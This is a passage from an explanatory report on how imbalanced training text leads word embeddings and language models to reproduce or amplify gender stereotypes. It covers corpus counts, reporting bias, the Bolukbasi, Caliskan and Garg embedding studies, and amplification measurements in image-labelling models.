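# Gender bias amplification from imbalanced training data: evidence from word embeddings, language models and name-swap tests

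## How unbalanced text can teach a model gender stereotypes

Gender bias in a language model is a systematic difference in how the model writes about men and women, or in how it responds to them. Much of it begins in the training corpus, the text (or, for some models, the labelled examples) from which a model learns. For example, a corpus might mention engineers thousands of times and, where it refers to them as "he" or "she", use "he" nine times out of ten. If a model trained on this corpus continues the sentence "The engineer missed the train because" with a pronoun, it will usually choose "he". No programmer wrote a rule linking engineers with men; the model learned the pattern from the text, just as it learned that "York" often follows "New".

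Unsurprisingly, a model learns the imbalance in its corpus. It is harder to find out whether the model writes "he" nine times in ten, as the corpus does, or 99 times in a hundred. It is a separate question whether the same model would rate a woman's application for an engineering job below an identical one from a man.

### Who appears in the text, and in which roles

Text can be unbalanced because it mentions one gender more often, places men and women in different roles, or leaves out what its writers expect readers to assume.

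The number of mentions is the easiest of these to measure, and Wikipedia is a convenient place to measure it. Developers use the encyclopedia to train large language models, as *Wikipedia at 25* (Seets, Lieb and Smith, 2026) points out, and its English edition has about 7 million articles and more than 5 billion words. On 20 June 2026, 435,186 of that edition's 2,135,812 biographies (20.38%) were about women, according to WikiProject Women in Red, a group of Wikipedia volunteers who write missing articles about women. The share was 15.53% in October 2014. It rises slowly because only 28% of the biographies that the edition gained during 2025 were about women. Other language editions seem to be at least as lopsided, according to *Women are somewhat under-represented on the English-language Wikipedia* (Koren, 2025).

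A gender imbalance in a body of text can come mostly from one topic. In 2023 the Wikipedia editor Andrew Gray found that women made up 24.5% of the site's biographies of living people born in the 1990s, but 50.5% when he left out athletes. Most of the gap in that age group therefore comes from the large number of articles about sportsmen. In a model's training data, thousands of articles about male footballers raise the total for men and also strengthen the association between men and sport.

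In at least one profession, the gap in Wikipedia coverage has reversed. *Women in blue?* (Bayer and Czarking0, 2026) describes a census of 2,104 women and 3,721 men on the biology faculties of major US research universities. Until 2018 the women were less likely than the men to have a Wikipedia biography, but by 2024 they were 25% more likely. Because the census includes many more men, there would still be about 1.4 biographies of men for every one of a woman. A model learns from the total amount of text, so a corpus can be unbalanced even when each professor has a fair chance of coverage.

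News text is also skewed. *Female expertise in public discourses*, a study of German media coverage of eight science-related issues, reviews earlier research that consistently found journalists cite women as experts less often than men, even relative to women's share of scientists.

In *How far can bias go?*, Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) searched Dolma, a public corpus of about three trillion tokens (words and pieces of words), for 220 occupations. They sampled 100,000 documents for each and checked which gendered words, such as "she", "uncle" or "wife", appeared in the same sentence as the job title. Only 28 of the 220 occupations appeared more often with female words than with male ones. "Homemaker" had the strongest association with female words, at 84.8%.

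The method is rough. It counts "The nurse handed the man his coat" as a male sentence, although the sentence doesn't indicate the nurse's gender. The result also mixes the two imbalances. Suppose that female words make up 30% of all gendered words in a corpus and 40% of those near "librarian". Male words still outnumber female ones near "librarian", but the female share is higher there than in the corpus overall. A model can learn both facts, but reporting only the majority gender leaves out the second.

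### What writers leave unsaid

*The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) cites official labour data showing that about 87% of nurses in the United States are women. Yet Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) observed in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* that "male nurse" is several times more frequent in written English than "female nurse", while "female quarterback" is more frequent than "male quarterback". Writers more often specify gender when it is unusual for the job. A program that only counted adjacent words would therefore rate nursing as a more male occupation than playing quarterback.

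This is an instance of reporting bias, the gap between how often things happen and how often people write about them. The term goes back to *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (Gordon and Van Durme, 2013), which compared word counts from roughly a trillion words of web text with common knowledge about the world. "Murdered" appeared 2.8 million times and "breathed" 725,000 times. The phrase "was late" appeared 368,922 times and "was on time" 23,997 times.

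Their explanation starts from Paul Grice, a philosopher of language, who held that speakers try to be as informative as they need to be and no more. People rarely mention that a man has two legs or that a pencil is yellow, because the listener would assume it. People also prefer to write about what interests them, which is why text mentions murder more often than breathing. Writers do still state unsurprising things that matter to them, such as a person's hair colour, and the resulting distortion differs between encyclopedias, novels and newspapers.

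Even when writers don't state an expected fact, their text can imply it. Gordon and Van Durme note that "Both my legs hurt" presupposes having two legs, and that mentioning a blue pencil implies that pencils are not always blue. English text can convey gender in a similar way. A writer who would never bother to write "female nurse" may well write that the nurse finished "her" shift, and the pronoun conveys the nurse's gender. Anyone measuring the gender skew of a corpus therefore has to decide which words to count, and counts of adjectives and pronouns can show opposite skews.

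Whether larger models overcome reporting bias depends on what the text omits. Earlier studies had found that smaller language models exaggerated it. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, asked much larger models, including GPT-3, for the typical colours of objects, and concluded that very large models can overcome some kinds of reporting bias that come from words appearing near each other. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026), however, finds that models trained on images and their captions perform poorly at the kinds of reasoning for which captions leave out the relevant information. Giving caption writers different instructions restored some of that information. The results probably differ because someone has written down the colour of most common objects, whereas caption writers almost always omit certain details. Neither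 study tested gender, so their findings apply to it only by analogy.

### How a model learns from neighbouring words

The earliest evidence on gender came from word embeddings. A word embedding, or word vector, is a list of numbers that represents a word and is learned from the words that appear near it. In one common method, the numbers start out random. The training program goes through the corpus, uses each word's numbers to guess the words around it, and adjusts the numbers after each guess to make the next one slightly better. After millions of sentences, words that occur in similar surroundings have similar numbers. "Tuesday" and "Thursday" end up with similar numbers even if they seldom share a sentence, because the same words surround both.

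The same process explains a finding that seems to conflict with the "male nurse" count. Bolukbasi and colleagues studied vectors made from Google News text, with 300 numbers for each word or phrase, and found "nurse" closer to "female" than to "male", although direct pairings pointed the other way. A word's vector depends on all the contexts in which the word appears. If "nurse" appears in the same kinds of sentences as "she" and "mother", it acquires similar numbers whether or not anyone writes "female nurse". Vectors can therefore overcome reporting bias at least some of the time, but only by capturing the stereotype more completely than a simple count would.

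A large language model is more complex and uses the whole preceding passage to predict the next word, so "nurse" can have different effects in a hospital report and in a novel. Its initial training is similar, though. The model predicts a word, and the training process compares the prediction with the word the human writer used and adjusts the model accordingly.

A training program treats a first name like any other word. "Mary" appears near "she", "her" and "sister", and near whatever jobs and pastimes writers have given to people called Mary. In the Google News vectors, terms from computer science lay closer to men's names than to women's. A name that was fashionable in 1940 also appears near different words from one that was fashionable in 2000, and the same is true of names common in one ethnic group or social class. The name signal is everything that a name suggests to a reader or a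 model, including gender, ethnicity, age and class. If a model responds differently to two names, gender is only one possible reason.

### Reproduction, amplification and unequal treatment

Reproduction means that a model's output shows the same skew as its training corpus. For example, if the corpus uses "he" for 90% of engineers, the model does too.

Amplification means that the output is more skewed than the corpus, in the same direction. A model that writes "he" for 97% of those engineers has amplified the skew. A model that writes "he" for 70% has reduced it, although men are still the majority. If the corpus has "she" for 80% of nurses, amplification would mean that the model writes "she" for more than 80% of them.

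The way software chooses words from a model's probabilities can amplify a skew in the training text. Suppose a model has learned its corpus perfectly and gives "he" a probability of 90%. If the software draws each answer at random according to those probabilities, "he" will come up about 90 times in a hundred, which reproduces the skew. If the software always takes the most likely word, "he" will come up every time, which amplifies the skew even though the model is the same.

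Unequal treatment means that a model responds differently to people who differ only in gender. Bolukbasi and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which a search engine uses word vectors to judge which pages in a university directory best fit a query. Two computer science doctoral students, John and Mary, have pages that are identical except for their names. Because the vectors place John's name nearer to computing terms, his page ranks higher. Researchers look for such effects with a swap test, which changes only a name, pronoun or gender word in an input and compares the outputs.

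Each of the three has to be measured separately. Reproduction and amplification are about proportions across many outputs, while unequal treatment is about how the model handles two inputs. A model could write "he" for 90% of engineers and still give John's and Mary's applications the same score. It could also make half the engineers in its stories women and still give Mary's application a lower score.

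### What the output is compared with

Whether a model exaggerates a gender imbalance depends on the baseline used for comparison. *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution* (Rudinger, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) gives two possible baselines for managers. In the US labour statistics it used, 38.5% of managers were women, but in a large collection of web news, only 5.18% of mentions of "manager" were female. If a model trained on that news text made 5% of the managers in its stories women, it would closely match the text but show far fewer women than the labour statistics.

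| Baseline | Women among managers | A model whose managers are 5% women |
|---|---|---|
| An even split | 50% | Far more skewed |
| US labour statistics | 38.5% | Far more skewed |
| The news text it learned from | 5.18% | About the same, so reproduction |

The output is identical in every row. A researcher who compared it with the labour statistics could report that the model greatly exaggerates the shortage of women managers, while one who compared it with the corpus would find no exaggeration. Both would be right, because the distortion happened before training, when journalists chose whom to write about. Studies often use "amplification" for either comparison, so readers have to check which baseline a study uses.

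Rudinger and colleagues found a more extreme result than the one in the invented example. They tested three programs that work out whom a pronoun refers to, and none ever matched a female pronoun to "manager". They attribute this partly to the programs having to choose a single answer, which can turn a difference in percentages into an all-or-nothing result. The finding is striking but rests on little evidence, because the test has only four sentences with a female pronoun for each occupation. Failing to link "she" to a manager is also not quite the same as estimating how many managers are women.

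Sometimes more than one target is defensible. For stories about a nurse whose gender the request leaves open, *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* says it would be better for Anthropic's model Claude to produce a balanced mix of genders, or at least to follow the real workforce. A model that made 87% of its nurses women would meet the second standard but fall well short of the first. Human beliefs can also serve as a baseline, as when Bolukbasi and colleagues asked crowd workers whether the associations in the vectors matched common stereotypes. The corpus is the right baseline for measuring how training changed the skew, but it doesn't determine what the output should look like.

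Most of these comparisons use two gender categories because the data behind them do. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics table *Employed people by sex, occupation, class of worker* divides the 163.0 million people employed in the third quarter of 2026 into men (85.8 million) and women (77.2 million). Corpus counts have a similar limit. Thaler and colleagues recognise gender as a spectrum but rely on lists of clearly male and clearly female words, and "they" is hard to add to such a list because it often refers to several people. Rudinger and colleagues included a neutral pronoun in their test sentences, but they too attributed their categories to the limits of the available datasets. Most of the measurements therefore provide little or no information about how models write about non-binary people.

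## 2016–2018: gender stereotypes are found in word vectors

In 2016 two research groups independently reported that widely used word vectors contained gender stereotypes. One group started from analogies and the other from a psychological test, but both used the same measure of how close two words' vectors are.

### Similarity and arithmetic with word vectors

Suppose that word vectors had two numbers instead of 300, and that training had produced these five:

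| Word | Vector |
|---|---|
| man | (4, 3) |
| woman | (3, 4) |
| nurse | (0, 5) |
| king | (8, 1) |
| queen | (7, 2) |

A vector of two numbers is an arrow on graph paper. The arrow for "man" goes four squares right and three up. Cosine similarity measures how closely two arrows point the same way. It is 1 for arrows in the same direction, 0 for arrows at right angles and −1 for opposite arrows, whatever their lengths. To calculate it, multiply the matching numbers, add up the products and divide by both lengths:

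cos(x, y) = (x · y) / (|x| × |y|)

For "nurse" and "woman", the products add up to 0 × 3 + 5 × 4 = 20. Both arrows are 5 squares long, so the similarity is 20/25, or 0.8. For "nurse" and "man", it is 15/25, or 0.6. The gap between the two similarities suggests bias. Bolukbasi and colleagues point out that the closeness of "nurse" to "woman" isn't necessarily a bias by itself, since nurses, women and men are all human.

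Programs can also add and subtract vectors. Subtracting "man" from "woman" gives (−1, 1), the step from "man" to "woman". Adding that step to "king" gives (7, 2), which is the vector for "queen". This is how a program solves the puzzle "man is to king as woman is to what?" With real vectors, the result almost never matches a word exactly, so the program picks the word whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to the result.

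The same procedure produces the famous analogy "man is to computer programmer as woman is to homemaker". The Google News set has single vectors for some phrases, including "computer programmer". Subtracting "man" from that vector and adding "woman" gives "homemaker" as the best match. The procedure also completes "father is to doctor as mother is to" with "nurse".

The standard method for completing analogies excludes the word the program started from, because that word is often the best match. It can therefore never produce the analogy "man is to computer programmer as woman is to computer programmer", a point that later critics raised.

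### Searching for analogies systematically

One striking analogy proves little, because someone may have tried many puzzles and published the worst answer. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore wrote a program that starts with "she" and "he" and finds matching pairs by itself. They began with the 50,000 most frequent words and phrases in the Google News vectors and kept the short, lower-case ones, which left 26,377. After scaling every vector to a length of 1, they scored each possible pair of words x and y:

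S(x, y) = cos(she − he, x − y) if |x − y| ≤ 1, and 0 otherwise

The cosine is high when the step from y to x points the same way as the step from "he" to "she". The condition keeps only pairs that are fairly close in meaning, since it limits the angle between them to 60 degrees, the angle at which two vectors of length 1 are a distance of 1 apart. Without it, the best-scoring partner for the vast majority of words would be "her", because "her" is so much more feminine than a word picked at random.

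Ten crowd workers in the United States then judged whether each of the 150 highest-scoring pairs made sense as an analogy and whether it reflected a gender stereotype. At least five accepted 72 pairs as appropriate, such as queen–king and waitress–waiter. The paper reports that at least five saw a stereotype in 29 pairs, including sewing–carpentry and nurse–surgeon. All ten saw one in midwife–doctor. For most of the remaining pairs, such as luscious–crisp, few workers answered yes to either question.

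The paper's appendix lists the votes for each pair, and they don't quite match that cut-off. Six or more workers saw a stereotype in 29 pairs, and five or more did in 38. The pair in the paper's title isn't on the list. It comes from the ordinary three-word puzzle, so the crowd result is better evidence. By the stricter count, about a fifth of the strongest she–he analogies were stereotypes, and nearly half were pairs that such a search should find.

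### From analogies to a gender direction

Bolukbasi and colleagues also ranked occupations by how far each one's vector pointed towards "she" or "he". Homemaker, nurse, receptionist and librarian were at the "she" end, and maestro, skipper, protege and philosopher were at the "he" end. The researchers asked ten crowd workers to label each occupation as stereotypically female, stereotypically male or neutral, then compared the ranking from these labels with the ranking from the vectors. The Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.51. They called this a strong correlation, though many occupations ranked differently in the two lists.

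They repeated the ranking with vectors that a different method, GloVe, produced from a web crawl. The two sets ranked the occupations very similarly, with a correlation of 0.81, so the stereotypes weren't specific to one news archive or one training program. This correlation was also higher than the one between the Google News ranking and the crowd's.

A single pair of words is an unreliable guide to gender because many words have other uses. "Man" can also be an exclamation or a verb, and "grandfather" can be a verb, as in "to grandfather a regulation". To reduce this noise, Bolukbasi and colleagues took ten pairs, including she–he, daughter–son and Mary–John, and calculated the one direction that accounted for most of the variation in the differences between their vectors. This gender direction is the line in the space of word vectors that best separates pairs such as "she" and "he".

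To check the pairs, they asked crowd workers for words gendered by definition, such as "menswear", and words gendered by stereotype, such as "sewing". A word counted as correctly sorted if it lay nearer to the member of the pair with the matching gender. The she–he pair correctly sorted 92% of the definitional words and 89% of the stereotypical ones. The first names Mary–John did worse on the definitional words (75%) but nearly as well on the stereotypical ones (87%).

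#### Direct and indirect bias

With a gender direction g, it is possible to put a number on the bias of a whole set of vectors. Direct bias is the average, over words that should be neutral, of how far each one points along g:

direct bias = average of |cos(w, g)|ᶜ over all neutral words w

The exponent c sets how strict the measure is. At c = 0 any lean counts fully, while at c = 1 a slight lean adds only a little. The vertical bars remove the sign, so male and female leans both add to the total.

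With c = 1, the direct bias of 327 occupations was 0.08. Bolukbasi and colleagues took this as confirmation that many occupations lean substantially along the gender direction. Random vectors in 300 dimensions would average about 0.05, so the typical occupation leans more than chance would produce, but not enormously more. The average also hides the extreme occupations, where the stereotypes are easiest to see.

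Gender can also affect the similarity of two words that both seem neutral. Bolukbasi and colleagues compared occupations with "softball" and "football". "Receptionist" was much closer to "softball", although receptionists have no particular connection with the sport. To find out how much of the similarity came from gender, they removed the part of each vector that lay along g, rescaled what was left and calculated the similarity again. The share of the original similarity that disappeared is the indirect bias:

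β(w, v) = (similarity before − similarity after) / similarity before

Gender accounted for 67% of the similarity between "receptionist" and "softball", compared with 35% for "waitress" and −1% for "pitcher", which is a softball term. The measure can't always show whether gender explains a similarity, because words often have several things in common. "Mathematician" and "geometry" both lean male, but they are similar because mathematicians study geometry. Bolukbasi and colleagues acknowledge that there are no known correct values to check these figures against.

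#### A claim of amplification without a measurement

Bolukbasi and colleagues repeatedly warn that using word vectors can amplify bias. Their example is the hypothetical search engine with John's and Mary's pages, but they didn't build it or count its results. Their measurements establish that the vectors had picked up stereotypes that people recognise. They didn't compare the strength of those stereotypes in the vectors with their strength in the news articles, so the experiments don't show whether training made them stronger.

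### Removing the gender direction

The second half of the paper proposes a repair, which the field came to call debiasing. The first step is to identify the words that should keep their gender. Bolukbasi and colleagues used dictionary definitions to find candidates and then chose 218 gender-specific words by hand, such as "sister" and "businesswoman". They trained a classifier, a program that learns from examples, on these words to extend the list to 6,449 of the 3 million words and phrases, and treated the rest as neutral. They admit that the choice is partly subjective, and their list includes debatable entries such as "feminism" and "beard".

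The first change, "neutralize", removes the gender direction from every neutral word. In the two-number example, the gender direction runs along (−1, 1). The vector for "nurse", (0, 5), is the sum of (−2.5, 2.5), which lies along that direction, and (2.5, 2.5), which lies at right angles to it. Neutralizing discards the first part. The new "nurse" has a similarity of 0.99 to both "man" and "woman". (The figure is that high only because a two-number vector has just one other direction left. With 300 numbers, most of a word's meaning would remain.)

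The second change, "equalize", deals with pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather". These differ in more than the gender direction, so a neutralized word like "babysit" could still be closer to "grandmother". Equalizing replaces the non-gender parts of the two vectors with their average and makes their gender parts equal and opposite. The pair then differs only along the gender direction, where "babysit" has no component, so "babysit" is equally close to both words.

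Equalizing also erases legitimate differences between words. A language program should assign a higher probability to "to grandfather a regulation" than to "to grandmother a regulation", but equalized vectors lose that distinction. Bolukbasi and colleagues offered a softer version that preserves more of the original distances, but it removed less bias.

After full debiasing, crowd workers judged 6% of the top 150 she–he analogies to be stereotyped, down from 19%. The vectors now completed "he is to doctor as she is to" with "physician" instead of "nurse". Pairs such as ovarian cancer–prostate cancer remained. Scores on standard tests of word similarity and analogies barely changed. Later researchers disputed how much of the stereotyping the method had removed.

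One objection to debiasing word vectors is that if they merely reflect society, perhaps people should change society rather than the vectors. Bolukbasi and colleagues replied that software can help in a small way by no longer adding to the problem. They conceded that the link between "he" and "computer programmer" might be a useful statistic in some applications, but recommended erring on the side of neutrality.

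### Borrowing a test from psychology

The second group adapted a psychological test, the Implicit Association Test (IAT), to word vectors. The IAT measures how quickly people sort words into categories. Most people are faster when flowers share a category with pleasant words and insects with unpleasant ones than when the pairing is reversed. Psychologists treat the difference in speed as a sign of how strongly a person associates the paired ideas, though they disagree about whether it reveals unconscious attitudes or something else.

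In 2017 Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, replaced reaction times with cosine similarity. Their Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), or association test for short, scores how much closer one set of words lies to a second set than to a third. In their best-known gender example, the words under test are eight male names (John, Paul, Mike and so on) and eight female ones (Amy, Joan, Lisa and so on). The comparison sets are eight career words, such as "salary" and "office", and eight family words, such as "parents" and "wedding". Each name w gets a score:

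s(w) = average cos(w, career words) − average cos(w, family words)

A positive score means that the name is closer to careers. The test then compares the two groups of names:

effect size = (average s of male names − average s of female names) / standard deviation of s over all names

The standard deviation measures how widely the scores are spread, so dividing by it makes the effect size a measure of how cleanly the two groups separate. Suppose John scores 0.05, Paul 0.03, Amy −0.03 and Lisa −0.05. The group averages differ by 0.08 and the standard deviation is about 0.041, so the effect size is about 1.9. If every score were ten times larger, the effect size would be the same. *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016), an early draft of the work, gives the maximum effect size as 2.

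Caliskan and colleagues used GloVe vectors from a web crawl of 840 billion tokens. The effect size for names was 1.81, which means that male and female names hardly overlapped. They calculated that randomly dividing the same names into two equal groups would produce a larger difference by chance about once in a thousand times or less. They found the same pattern for school subjects. Compared with female words, male words were closer to mathematics (effect size 1.06) and science (1.24) than to the arts.

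About 39,000 people who took the career and family IAT online produced an effect size of 0.72. Caliskan and colleagues warn against concluding from this that the vectors were more than twice as biased as people. The human figure describes variation between people, while the WEAT figure describes variation between words, so the two are on different scales. A high WEAT score is therefore not evidence that the vectors amplified bias, either from human beliefs or from the corpus.

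The result for names, careers and families also held in the Google News vectors, with an effect size of 1.89. But the effect size for European-American names being closer to pleasant words than African-American names fell from 1.41 to 0.58, and a similar difference between young and old people's names disappeared. Some of the names are rare in Google News, which makes their vectors noisier.

#### Stereotypes and facts in the same vectors

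Caliskan and colleagues also asked whether the vectors contained accurate information about gender. They scored 50 occupation words by how much closer each was to female words than to male ones. The scores had a correlation of 0.90 with the share of women in each job in the 2015 US labour statistics. For 50 names that both men and women use, such as Kelly, Tracy and Jamie, the scores had a correlation of 0.84 with the share of women among people with each name in the 1990 US census.

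The 0.90 correlation doesn't prove that the vectors reproduce reality without exaggeration. It measures whether two sets of numbers rise and fall together, and would still be 0.90 if every occupation's gender lean in the vectors were twice as strong. The comparison also uses labour statistics as its baseline, so it doesn't show how the vectors relate to the corpus.

Caliskan and colleagues also use the word "amplify" in this paper, but only to mean that word vectors make an association easier to detect. They say that methods such as GloVe substantially amplify the signal in raw word counts, and they cite pilot studies in which the counts alone gave much weaker results.

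Their most direct evidence about a product's behaviour comes from Google Translate. Turkish has one pronoun, "o", for both "he" and "she". When they entered the Turkish for "O is a doctor. O is a nurse.", the program returned "He is a doctor. She is a nurse." The same happened with Finnish, Estonian, Hungarian and Persian. Since the original sentences didn't indicate gender, the program must have added it. But the test covered only two occupations and didn't measure how often each pronoun had accompanied them in the program's training text.

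### A century of text against the census

If word vectors reflect the text they are trained on, vectors trained on old books should reflect older stereotypes. Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Word embeddings quantify 100 years of gender and ethnic stereotypes*, using a separate set of vectors for each decade from the 1910s to the 1990s. Other researchers had made these vectors from Google Books and a collection of historical American English.

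Their measure is simpler than WEAT. They averaged the vectors of words for women, such as "she" and "female", and did the same with words for men. They measured the distance from each average to each occupation word. The difference between the two distances is the word's gender bias.

In the modern Google News vectors, gender bias across occupations accounted for about half of the variation in women's share of the workforce (an r² of 0.499). Caliskan and colleagues found a closer fit (a correlation of 0.90, or an r² of 0.81), but the two studies used different vectors, formulas and lists of jobs. Occupations with about equal numbers of men and women had little bias in the vectors.

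The historical vectors were noisier. Their relationship with census data was statistically significant in every decade, but in the weakest decade it accounted for only about 12% of the variation. The published paper also reports that even occupations with equal numbers of men and women were consistently closer to words for men. The 2017 preprint, *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes* by Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues, had reported that these occupations were roughly neutral in each decade.

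The average bias against women in occupations shrank steadily from the 1950s to the 1990s, as women entered more of those jobs. A given bias score corresponded to about the same share of women in an occupation in any decade, so scores can be compared over time.

#### Stereotypes that the workforce doesn't explain

Garg and colleagues then tested whether the modern vectors reflected more than who held each job. Using the crowd workers' ratings of occupations from Bolukbasi and colleagues, they calculated how much more female or male each job was rated than its workforce would predict, and then did the same for the vectors. The two sets of deviations had a correlation of 0.811. When people thought of a job as more female than it was, the vectors usually deviated in the same direction.

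They conclude from this that the language of Google News is more biased than occupation data can account for. The finding is good evidence that the vectors reflect stereotypes as well as employment statistics. But the comparison is with the workforce rather than the news text the vectors were trained on, so the excess bias isn't evidence of amplification.

Garg and colleagues also studied how the gender bias of adjectives changed over time. The adjectives most strongly associated with women were "charming", "placid" and "delicate" in 1910, and "maternal", "morbid" and "artificial" in 1990. The bias changed most sharply between the 1960s and the 1970s, at the height of the women's movement in the United States. From the 1960s, words for competence, such as "intelligent" and "logical", slowly became more associated with women. If this small trend continued for about 30 years beyond the data,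 the words would become neutral a little after 2020. Words for physical appearance showed no significant change.

Garg and colleagues caution against reading much into the rank of any single word. "Hysterical" was among the five adjectives most associated with women in 1920 and had dropped out of the top 100 by 1990, which fits its decline as a medical diagnosis. Yet in the Google News vectors it was still more strongly associated with women than "emotional" was. In surveys from 1977 and 1990, people rated how male or female 230 adjectives seemed, and their ratings matched the vectors only weakly.

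### Comparisons with people's reaction times

Caliskan and colleagues had shown that word vectors and people share stereotypes, but not that the vectors can predict how people respond. Later studies compared the two directly. Lewis and Lupyan (2020) measured gender associations in the text of 25 languages and compared them with IAT results from 656,636 people. Speakers of languages with stronger gender associations in their text tended to have stronger implicit associations. The associations were also related to how much a language marks gender in its occupation words.

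*Gender stereotypes embedded in natural language are stronger in more economically developed and individualistic countries* reports the pattern in its title, based on WEAT tests of Wikipedia in 82 languages and web text in 75. Translating the word lists weakens such comparisons, because a translated word may carry different associations. *Gender Stereotypes in Natural Language* reports consistent stereotypes across more than 65 million words of conversation, books, films and television, including language from children and adults. These findings are all correlations, so they fit both the idea that people learn stereotypes from language and the idea that people express stereotypes they already hold.

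The test is harder to apply to language models, because many of them give the same word a different vector in each sentence. One solution, described in *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations* (2019), is to put words from the WEAT lists into short templates such as "T likes A" and "T is interested in A", where T might be "she" and A a word for mathematics. The score is based on the probabilities the model gives to words.

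The largest comparison with human data is *Modelling Implicit Bias in Gender–Career Associations*, by Porshnev, Kiy and colleagues. They used response times from 802,070 people in the United States and the United Kingdom who took the gender–career IAT between 2005 and 2021. They tested whether distances between words in 25 kinds of language model, with 675 variants, could predict how quickly people responded to each pair of words. The models ranged from simple word counts to 12 large language models from the Llama and Mistral families.

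Which model did best depended on the measure. The highest correlation, ignoring its sign, was 0.659, for a version of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The best of the older word2vec models, the type behind the Google News vectors, reached 0.597 after training on only about 200 million words of British television subtitles. That small model came out slightly ahead when models were judged by how much they added to predictions from word length and frequency. Fewer than half of the 675 variants improved significantly on those predictions.

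The sign of the correlation also matters, because if people and models share an association, people should respond faster to words that are closer together in the model. Most of the older models fitted this pattern, but the large language models and GloVe consistently showed the reverse. Porshnev and colleagues rejected changes from post-training, the later training that turns a model into an assistant, as the main explanation because GloVe has no such training and shows the same reversal.

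They also noticed that the large models separate personal names sharply from ordinary nouns, and that people respond faster to names. Some of the high correlation may therefore come from the difference between names like "Rebecca" and nouns like "business", rather than from gender. This doesn't clearly explain the reversal, though. They report that names were closer together in the models and that people responded to them faster, which should have pushed the correlation in the expected direction.

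## 2017–2022: measuring whether a model exaggerates its training data

The word-vector studies compared models with human beliefs, labour statistics and the census. Much of the early work comparing models with their own training data used photographs, because people had already labelled them with who was in the picture and what they were doing.

### Why the most accurate guess exaggerates

Suppose 70 of 100 training photographs show women, and a model must label new photographs from the same source "woman" or "man", but the new ones are too blurred to contain any clue. A model that always answers "woman" will be right 70% of the time. A model that answers "woman" at random 70% of the time will preserve the proportion in the training data, but will be right only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58). If training rewards accuracy alone, it favours the model that always answers "woman",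 and a 70% majority in the data becomes 100% in the model's answers.

Most photographs do contain clues, and the better the clues, the smaller the exaggeration. Leino, Black and colleagues (2018), in *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification*, worked out how much smaller for a simple case. Suppose the only clue is hair length, which follows a bell curve for each gender. The curves are equally wide, and their centres are D standard deviations apart. If p is the true share of women, the most accurate possible classifier answers "woman" this often:

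share = 1 − (1 − p) × Φ(β + D/2) − p × Φ(β − D/2), where β = −ln(p / (1 − p)) / D

Φ(x) is the part of a standard bell curve that lies below x. With women in 70% of the photographs, the formula gives these results:

| Distance between the curves (D) | How often the classifier answers "woman" |
|---|---|
| 0 (no clue) | 100% |
| 0.5 | 96% |
| 1 | 83% |
| 2 | 73% |
| 3 | 71% |

If half the photographs show women, there is no skew to exaggerate, and the formula gives 50% for any D above zero. Leino and colleagues found a similar pattern in four real datasets on subjects such as banknotes and diabetes, where classifiers chose the more common answer 2 to 12 percentage points too often. They conclude that some amplification is unavoidable in the most accurate classifier, because removing it would cause more errors.

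This applies only when the model has to commit to one answer instead of reporting probabilities.

### Counting cooks in photographs

*Men Also Like Shopping* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2017) reports the best-known measurement of amplification. Language researchers often cite the paper, but its models label images rather than generate text. It uses two sets of photographs. The first, imSitu, has labels for the activity and for who is doing it. Zhao and colleagues removed activities that don't usually involve people, which left 212 verbs and about 60,000 images. The second, COCO, has labels for objects such as forks and keyboards but not for gender, so they looked for "man" or "woman" in each image's human-written captions and discarded images whose captions mentioned both. That left 66 objects that often appear with people.

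The models predicted gender and activity (or objects) together using a conditional random field, which scores combinations of labels, so one label can influence another. This helps when part of a picture is unclear. For example, a spatula makes "cooking" more likely. But if most cooks in the training images are women, "cooking" also makes "woman" more likely.

For each activity or object o and gender g, the bias score is the share of images with that gender:

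b(o, g) = images with o and g / images with o and either gender

Zhao and colleagues calculated this score from the training labels and again from the model's labels on new images. They assumed that the new images had the same mix of people and activities as the training images. The result for cooking became famous:

| | Women | Men | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training images of cooking | 66–67% | 33% | about 33 points |
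| Images the model labelled as cooking | 84% | 16% | 68 points |

According to the paper's summary, cooking is "over 33% more likely" to involve women than men in the training data, and the model increases the disparity to 68%. Both figures are gaps in percentage points between women's share and men's share, not women's share of cooks. Women's share rose by about 18 points, from two women for every man to about five.

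Cooking was an extreme case. To find the average effect, Zhao and colleagues took the gender that held the majority for each item in training and calculated how much its share changed:

mean amplification = (1 / number of items) × sum of (share in predictions − share in training)

If women's share of cooks rose by 0.18 and men's share of drivers fell by 0.02, the mean amplification over these two activities would be 0.08.

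On images the models had not seen in training, average amplification was 0.050 for the imSitu verbs and 0.036 for the COCO objects. (The paper's table of results gives 0.032 for the same COCO images.) This means the majority gender's share rose by about 5 percentage points for the average verb and 3 or 4 for the average object. Amplification varied widely, and only 46% of verbs and 66% of objects showed any. The model labelled 88% of the people serving as women, up from 60% in the training data, and 100% of the people tuning something as men, up from 88%.

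Amplification was larger for items that were already heavily skewed. When one gender had more than 70% of an item's training images, mean amplification was 0.072 for verbs and 0.081 for objects. The blurred-photograph example suggests why a majority might grow, but it doesn't explain why larger majorities would grow more when they have less room to do so.

#### Correcting a whole batch of labels

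Zhao and colleagues also proposed a correction called a corpus-level constraint, which requires the share of men for each activity to stay within 5 percentage points of the training share. The constraint applies to a batch of images rather than to each one separately. The program labels every image, finds the activities with too many men or women, and lowers the scores of the overused combinations of gender and activity. It repeats these steps up to 100 times.

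| Test images | Mean amplification before | After | Recognition score before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| imSitu | 0.042 | 0.025 | 24.14% | 24.01% |
| COCO | 0.040 | 0.021 | 45.40% | 45.38% |

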